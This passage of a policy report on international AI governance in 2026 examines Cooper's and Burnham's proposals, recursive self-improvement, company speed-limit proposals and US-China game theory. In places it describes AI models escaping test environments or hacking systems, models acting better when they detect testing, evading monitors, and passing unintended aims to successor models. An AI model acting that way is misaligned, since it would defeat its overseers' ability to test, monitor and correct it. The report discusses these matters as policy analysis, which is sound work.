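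Britain would also have to change its own law. On 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed what it saw as missing from AI regulation, including powers to get access to models, compulsory reports of incidents, a power to stop dangerous activity, and independent checks on companies' safety claims. If the gang had used a model hosted in Britain to attack a hospital in France, the French government would have faced much the same problem. Ministers will find it hard to ask other countries to impose duties that British companies do not have.

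### Proposals for stronger agreements

Campaigners and researchers have asked for much more than Cooper did. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on ways to enforce those limits. The deadline is less than a month away, and governments have not reached an agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

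The draft treaty on superintelligence shows what such a ban would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training, restrict some research and inspect the chips. The treaty answers most of the questions that Cooper left open, but it would require both countries to stop a race that each hopes to win.

These proposals address a different danger from hers, so neither kind of rule can replace the other. Their supporters mainly fear that people will lose control of future systems, while Cooper spoke about people who misuse AI. A ban on superintelligence would not protect the hospitals, because existing models may already be good enough for the attack. A duty to cut off hackers would do little about a model that its own developer could not control.

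A compact proposed by LawAI, a research institute for AI law, would go further than Cooper's request but stop short of a ban. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting them, for instance by refusing to sell those countries advanced chips or cloud computing. The compact would give countries a reason to join and something to lose by staying out, neither of which Cooper addressed.

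But the compact relies on American and allied control over chips for its force, so it is a poor way to bring in China, which could see it as an American export ban under another name. A Chinese commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on risk categories, incident reports and testing methods, but rejects any arrangement in which "one side writes the standards" and the other submits to inspection. Cooper wanted China to help write the rules, while LawAI's plan would work better if governments had given up hope of China's participation and wanted an agreement among friendly countries.

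### Whether weak principles are a good start

Countries join weak agreements more readily than strong ones. The United States refused to sign in Paris in 2025 and stayed out of the stronger declaration there in November 2026. It did sign the New Delhi text, which required nothing, and so did China. Chatham House thinks Britain needs the support of both countries for its own effort on AI in 2027. If so, Britain may have to begin with something closer to the New Delhi text than to a treaty.

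Weak agreements can also grow stronger. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to research and further talks but set no limits on any chemical. Two years later they used it to negotiate the Montreal Protocol. Something similar has begun to happen with the Seoul commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that new laws increasingly build the companies' frameworks into reporting requirements. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Legislators found this easier because companies had already written frameworks.

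Rivals can also gain experience by working together on something small. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974, the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions, but they brought it into force only in 1990, after the experiment.

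The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues that countries can agree on what a rule should achieve and let each choose its own method. They might all agree, for instance, that frontier models must be independently tested before release. The United States could use private testers and China a state laboratory. This is a sensible way to read Cooper's "consensus on how to approach safety", though each country would still need a reason to believe the other's results.

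Governments have already tried agreeing on principles, which is the case against settling for them now. In the almost three years between Bletchley and Cooper's essay, the declarations became vaguer while the models became more dangerous. Nine governments back the stronger text of November 2026, compared with 29 countries for Bletchley. Nobody has yet produced an agreement on frontier AI that is both demanding and widely supported.

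A weak agreement can also take the place of a better one. Ministers who have signed a declaration can tell voters that they have acted, and companies can use it to argue that new laws are unnecessary. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, call one danger "hollowness", meaning that new UN bodies could exist without achieving much. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments as a step forward but said that regulation would have to follow. Without regulation, companies that keep their promises bear costs that careless competitors avoid.

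The ozone convention worked as a first step because governments went straight on to negotiate limits and scientists could measure changes in the ozone layer. An AI declaration with no date for the next stage and nothing to measure is unlikely to develop in the same way. Cooper's request would be worth pursuing if the principles came with at least one duty that outsiders could check. Incident reporting is the obvious candidate because it is cheap, the Paris signatories have already accepted the idea, and the Fudan commentary lists it among the subjects on which Washington and Beijing could work together.

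## The British proposal of November 2026 to keep humans in control

In July, Cooper asked for international rules on AI without saying what should be in them. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on the Liaison Committee about four guardrails he wanted countries to agree on. His main fear was that AI systems might soon build their own successors and that people might lose control of them, whereas Cooper had talked about people misusing AI.

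### How the government's main fear changed

Ministers already knew about this danger. The Bletchley Declaration covers it, and in 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter about AISI that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

Human control of AI became a political subject in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, fearing that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, helped by AI company chiefs' calls for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about "superintelligence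 arising from recursive self-improvement" (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). When MPs asked Burnham about the warnings, he acknowledged "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The same month, he promised to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

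On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. The government published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the same afternoon Burnham read two passages from it to MPs.

In one passage, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the other, they said they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems,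 according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

AISI was therefore confident about what companies are doing now, but openly unsure where it will lead. Burnham was bolder, adding after the first passage that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment. Burnham also spoke of a "dangerous tipping point".

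### How recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI in research. AI agents already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. The primer defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of this work, so that no human needs to intervene. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in the United States, defines it more loosely, as a loop in which a system improves itself and uses the improved version to make further improvements. A company whose staff still choose the research questions has not reached recursive self-improvement by AISI's definition, even if its models write all its code.

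People could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems without any recursive self-improvement. The models that reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer had not built themselves. Recursive self-improvement might be safe if people could properly test each model before it built the next.

The danger is that they would not have time. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring what models can do, assessing the risks and testing safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 12 months to develop a new model and testers need 4 months to examine it. Each model makes research twice as fast, but each advance takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Then:

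next interval = last interval × growth in difficulty ÷ growth in speed

The interval between new models shrinks from 12 months to 9, 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8, so in less than three years the company is producing them faster than anyone can test them. But if each advance takes three times as much work as the last, the interval grows from 12 months to 18, then 27, and testers have more time with each model. People who disagree about recursive self-improvement often disagree about whether the speed of research or the work required for each advance grows faster.

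Mistakes could also build up. AISI points out that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes the next. A model with an aim its developers did not intend might pass that aim on through the code and training data it produced. If other models did most of the checking, people might still have an off switch but not know when to use it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, because how well people secure, monitor and shape each system would matter much more.

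Even partial automation bears on Cooper's fears. AISI says it could bring forward the abilities that attackers need for serious cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How near it is

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

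A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but automating 26% of the work would speed up research only modestly. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, the work would take 74% as long, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. It would be 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last part of the work, which is probably the hardest. AISI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models.

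Outsiders have struggled to settle the question. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated. In autumn 2026 METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal evidence. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it.

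AISI's cautious wording fits this evidence better than Burnham's "tipping point". AI is speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown whether or when full automation will follow.

### The four guardrails

The Prime Minister's Office described each guardrail in a single clause, so readers have to partly infer what a developer would have to do.

#### Human control

Burnham's first guardrail is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A developer would have to monitor what its models do, including the models its own staff use, and keep a reliable way to stop them. Inspectors could have a model attempt forbidden actions in a simulated company, then count how many the monitors catch and measure how long someone takes to stop the model. Anthropic has already published measurements of how well it oversees its agents.

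But Burnham set no pass mark. A monitor that caught 99% of forbidden actions would still miss 100 in every 10,000, and a model that detected that it was being tested might behave better than usual. It is also unclear who "we" are, since a model that writes convincing letters for a fraudster is doing what its user wants.

#### Openness about risks

Developers would have to tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. An auditor could check this by comparing a company's internal records with its reports and measuring how long it took to report each incident. For this check to work, the rule would have to define an incident and set a deadline. The government has a precedent for the deadline in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack.

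It is harder to decide how much developers should disclose. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers' work. If that is right, complete openness could accelerate the race that worries Burnham. Developers could show the evidence to a government body in confidence, but the public would then have to trust that body's account of it.

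#### Independent checking

Independent experts would check whether developers were managing the risks, and Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies. A standard could list the records and models the experts must see, and the experts could publish how many of their requests a company refused. The standard would also have to specify who chooses and pays the experts, and whether the company may edit their findings. METR's arrangement with Anthropic included one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the findings depended on it.

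The wording lets experts check a developer but not stop it. Even checking may not be possible, because developers give AISI access voluntarily. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham has offered companies AISI's help with testing, but the offer does not oblige them to give it access.

#### AI for good

Burnham's last guardrail is the vaguest. Under it, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Pollsters can measure confidence, but it may not reflect how careful developers are, because a reckless developer might have good publicity and a careful one might work in a country where people distrust AI. Most people also don't use AI for science or medicine.

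The part about bad actors is easier to test. A developer would have to check customers who wanted dangerous abilities, protect its models from theft, and pay specialists to try to break its safeguards. Taken literally, the guardrail also rules out publishing the weights of any dangerous model, since anyone could download them. Burnham did not say whether he meant this or who counts as a bad actor. Governments would disagree about whether one another's intelligence services do.

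None of the four guardrails mentions recursive self-improvement. A developer could monitor its models, report honestly, admit inspectors and turn away criminals while automating more of its research every month.

### The route to a Manchester Compact

AISI has to fill many of these gaps. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, though they will be international only if other countries adopt them. It has done some of the groundwork in its technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and test frontier models, which Daws (2026) reported on in October in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

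Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the Miami summit. Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during 2027. He described the guardrails as the start of a conversation and said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom. He has not said whether the compact would be binding. The G20 works by consensus and cannot force its members to keep their promises, so the compact's success depends heavily on American and Chinese support.

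The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. If models keep improving at hacking at the rate AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks they can complete will be about five times as long by the summit. An interim agreement on incident reports in the spring would be more useful than a more ambitious agreement in the autumn.

At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not include a law requiring developers in Britain to follow the guardrails.

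### Comparison with Cooper's request

| | Cooper, July 2026 | Burnham, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Hostile states, criminals and extremists who use AI | AI that builds itself and escapes human control |
| Reason for urgency | Nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima | AISI's letter and a rise in AI-assisted attacks |
| What to agree on | Safety principles and standards, not specified | Four guardrails, with standards from AISI |
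| Who would check | Not stated | Independent experts |
| Who must agree | The United States, China and other leading AI nations | G20 members, which include both |
| Place and date | Not stated | Miami in December 2026, then Britain's presidency in 2027 |
| Legal force | Not stated | Not stated |
| Britain's part | To bring countries together | To bring countries together and share AISI's expertise |

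Burnham's proposal is more useful to a negotiator than Cooper's call for rules because it has a subject, a timetable and an organisation to write the details. It is also based on evidence about AI, while Cooper relied on an analogy with nuclear weapons. Both wanted rules before a disaster, and his last guardrail addresses her concern about misuse.

Cooper's essay may not have led to Burnham's proposal. Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Byrne said the guardrails also echoed his own committee's report of two weeks earlier. The events of the autumn could explain Burnham's change of emphasis even if Cooper had never written about AI.

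### The companies' proposals

Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November. He asked them what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. The official account of the calls records no promises. Burnham also planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He later told MPs that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

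On the day Burnham addressed MPs, OpenAI and Amodei published proposals that went further than his. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the aims its developers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

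Such a limit needs a measure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported a week earlier that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wanted to use perplexity as part of one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the right next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model might have a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

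Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures, as Pachocki had done for OpenAI, but found three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model later gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research"), a summary by the Japanese news site oaoage, gives the other two problems. Developers can shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

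Figures for OpenAI's models, which oaoage also gives, show the first problem:

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan is right that loss cannot be the only limit. A limit on loss would have applied equally to GPT-4o and o1, though o1 scored 15.5 points higher, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Anthropic prefers combining measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to verify, as METR found at Anthropic.

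In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. The first three resemble Burnham's guardrails, while the speed limit addresses a danger that Burnham warned about but left out of the guardrails. Both companies have commercial reasons to like rules that also restrain their rivals, but this does not make a speed limit a bad idea. Governments should set the limit themselves rather than leave it to the companies.

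### Criticism of the guardrails

Amodei rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown would need an international deal, and Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. The objection applies even more strongly to Burnham's guardrails, which don't limit the speed of development.

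Others had already asked Britain to do more. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the government to license frontier developers and ban AI that improves itself autonomously. PoliticsHome's July article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* made the broader demand in its title. In August the Labour-supporting blogger oliritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* for binding rules on the most powerful models themselves. If engineers estimated that a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, the blogger wrote, governments would regulate its design as well as its use. In September Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the Prime Minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence.

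These critics have found a gap, but a ban on recursive self-improvement is hard to write. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish such self-improvement from routine AI development. A rule against all use of AI in AI research would stop companies from using a model to find bugs. A rule against fully automated research might never apply, because a company could keep one person to approve every result without reading it. Regulators could instead require companies to report how much of their research is led by AI, and require a safety test for each increase. The guardrails could include such a rule, but nobody has added one yet.

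Sceptics object to the warnings themselves. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, argued that anyone who puts the chance of human extinction above 10% should explain how they reached the number and what evidence would change it. This is fair, but AISI's letter meets the demand only partly. The directors were open about their uncertainty, but companies keep secret much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving AI.

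Sceptics have less reason to oppose the guardrails than to oppose a pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor already support compulsory incident reports. A stronger objection is that a government preoccupied with AI that builds itself may neglect people who already use AI for crime, possibly including those who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. Only the last of the four guardrails deals directly with such criminals, and it is the vaguest.

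## Whether the United States and China would agree

Cooper's fifth premise is that the United States, China and other leading AI nations can agree on safety principles and standards. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but did not agree to limit what either country builds.

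### A model of the race

Suppose each country can either race, by building the most powerful AI as fast as it can, or hold back, by accepting limits that leave time to test each model. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for the United States, then for China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **United States races** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

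If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 4, though each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country does better by breaking it.

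These scores leave out the danger of racing. Suppose both governments come to believe that racing could cause a disaster that would lower each country's score by 20 points, whoever was responsible. If the chance of disaster is 15% when one country races and 20% when both do, each country's expected loss is 3 points (15% of 20) in the first case and 4 points (20% of 20) in the second.

| | China holds back | China races |
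|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now each country does best by copying the other. If China holds back, the United States gets 6 by holding back and only 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, which takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, but may each be tempted away by a hare. An agreement to hold back can last, but so can a race. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, a government should hold back when:

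6q − (1 − q) > 5q

This is true when q is more than one half, so each government has to think it more likely than not that the other will keep its word.

The outcome depends on how much the two countries fear a disaster. In this example, if each would lose less than about 13 points in a disaster, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would lose between 13 and 40, they are in a stag hunt. Above 40, each would hold back even if the other raced.

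Reliable verification can have the same effect even if neither government fears a disaster. In the first table, if inspectors catch 75% of secret racing early enough for the other country to join in, both countries then get 4. A country that cheats can therefore expect 25% × 8 + 75% × 4, or 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping the agreement. The other country can expect 3.5, slightly less than the 4 it would get by racing too. This is again a stag hunt, but now each government needs to be only about one-third sure that the other will keep the agreement. For this to work, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheating in time, and the equipment for that probably won't be ready before the 2030s.

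Neither method works on a government that expects to win. If the United States scored 7 when both countries raced, it would prefer a race to an agreement that China kept perfectly. Trump came close to saying this in July. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by the head of a Geneva security centre, quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Such a government would have a reason to hold back only if it feared disaster more or became less sure of winning.

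The scores also depend on what each government thinks the other would do with a lead. In *The God Test*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith interviews the writer Robert Wright about a book of the same name. Goldsmith doubted that the United States would use superintelligent AI to bring down China's government, because a revolution there would be disastrous for the world economy. Wright replied that the important question was whether Beijing feared such an attempt, and that governments are known for exaggerating threats. In a stag hunt, two countries that would both rather stop will still race if each expects the other to, which supports Wright's reply. Wright also warned that a country afraid of falling behind for good might attack the leader first, a danger the tables omit.

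### American policy

The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, but it has controlled American models itself. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, five days before Cooper's essay. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

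The withdrawal shows that Washington can already take a model off the market quickly, so it could keep a promise to do so in defined circumstances. But it has made no such promise to other countries. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it harder for foreign governments to tell whether a decision is about safety or about keeping the American lead.

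At a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, American officials urged other members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). They also planned to press members not to create new oversight bodies before the leaders met in Miami, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Later that month Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

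Before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Department of Justice (DOJ) can prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes, but relying on it is almost the opposite of the international rules Cooper wanted. Prosecutors usually act after the harm, have little power over a gang that a foreign government protects, and cannot charge a model that attacked without instructions.

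By November Trump had softened a little. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told an interviewer that both leaders favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the minimum is low enough, or if Trump would accept limits agreed with Xi but not those set by an international body.

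American officials also disagree with one another, as Curi (2026) described in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the talks with China, but the Commerce Department runs the export controls, and he has differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether Bessent could deliver any concession he offered. A treaty would last longer than a personal understanding between leaders, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

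### Chinese policy

China speaks much more favourably about international rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg reports that the organisation has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Xi said in September, standing beside Trump, that AI should remain "always under human control".

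In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) noted that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's. But Xi gives up little by endorsing AI safety, and China has commercial reasons to favour international governance. Roytburg describes looser American controls on chips as one of Xi's main requests in Washington. That week Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States instead tightened its restrictions again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

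A Tsinghua University scholar argues in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that countries compete even over what counts as an AI risk. The scholar says that American talk of "frontier models" makes American companies indispensable to any solution, that Europe emphasises ethics because it is good at regulation, and that China calls AI safety a "global public good" to challenge Western dominance. The scholar would let different systems of rules compete rather than seek a single agreement. This explains why a shared vocabulary has been hard to find, but it goes too far in treating the risks themselves as constructed, because whether a model helps someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on which government assesses it.

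China's domestic rules are stricter than Britain's. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must assess its security and register it with the internet regulator, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-made content. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Many of these questions test for political content that the Communist Party forbids, which is unrelated to Cooper's fears. But the regulator already knows how to test models before release and could add questions about hacking or biological weapons. China's voluntary safety framework of 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control over AI.

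In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website or app. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

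The draft leaves a large gap because it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and criminals can remove their safeguards. A limit on releasing dangerous weights would directly address Cooper's fears, but it would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, which mostly sell access to closed models.

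Limits on open weights would also hurt defenders. In the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its attempts to use them in its defence, so its staff turned to an open Chinese model. An agreement on open weights would probably need an exception for trusted defenders.

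### What they have discussed and agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they agreed on nothing specific. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement addressed a grave danger, but it was easy to reach because neither country was planning to let software decide to launch its missiles, and it included no way to check compliance.

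Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York that month and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, apparently not counting the talks under Biden.

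After the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. In the Chinese account, covered in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi also said the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. This is the closest either leader has come to Cooper's main concern.

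The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The names may not matter, but a channel for reporting incidents needs a shared definition of an incident, and neither text gives one. Without one, an American official might report a model that escaped its test environment, while a Chinese official might report one that spread forbidden political material.

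The channel was still a plan in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted to use the Shenzhen meeting to set it up and to exchange methods of testing models. Shared tests would move the two countries from principles towards standards, which Cooper had requested and no earlier declaration had provided. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working or that they have exchanged tests.

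The main result from Shenzhen was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described a narrower promise, that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose its own target, and an officer who approved a computer's list of 200 targets without reading it would still count as "involved". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

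Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. They have moved quickly by diplomatic standards, going in six months from signing nothing to accepting a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle for military AI. But none of these would require either country to slow down, withhold a model or admit an inspector.

### Responses to Cooper and Burnham

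Neither government appears to have replied publicly to Cooper's essay. Burnham's proposal for the G20 drew a little more attention, though in press reports rather than official replies. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico report, described American reservations about the proposal and Chinese ambitions that Britain would have to accommodate.

The two countries' existing positions suggest which of Burnham's guardrails they might accept. Xi already talks about human control of AI, and he and Trump have accepted a version of it for war. They have also agreed in principle to report incidents to each other, though not to the other G20 members or the public.

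Independent checks would be much harder to agree on. Each government wants to examine its own companies' models, and neither has offered to let a rival's experts do so. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain, a close ally, but reversed that request by October. The United States and China could both agree to checks that are independent only of the company, but neither would have much reason to trust the other's results.

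### Whether rivalry rules out agreement

Pessimists can point out that the United States and China distrust each other about much more than AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) notes their long-standing disputes over trade and Taiwan. Bessent argues that the American lead in AI is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A government that believes this will see a slowdown as a loss of security, even if it also fears losing control of its own models.

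Wright thinks AI companies make the problem worse by telling the US government that "China will win" if it slows them down, and he expects that argument to succeed in the current political climate. Some company leaders have become less firmly opposed to slowing down. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. But a US company that pauses voluntarily can resume work whenever it likes, so its pause gives the Chinese government little assurance.

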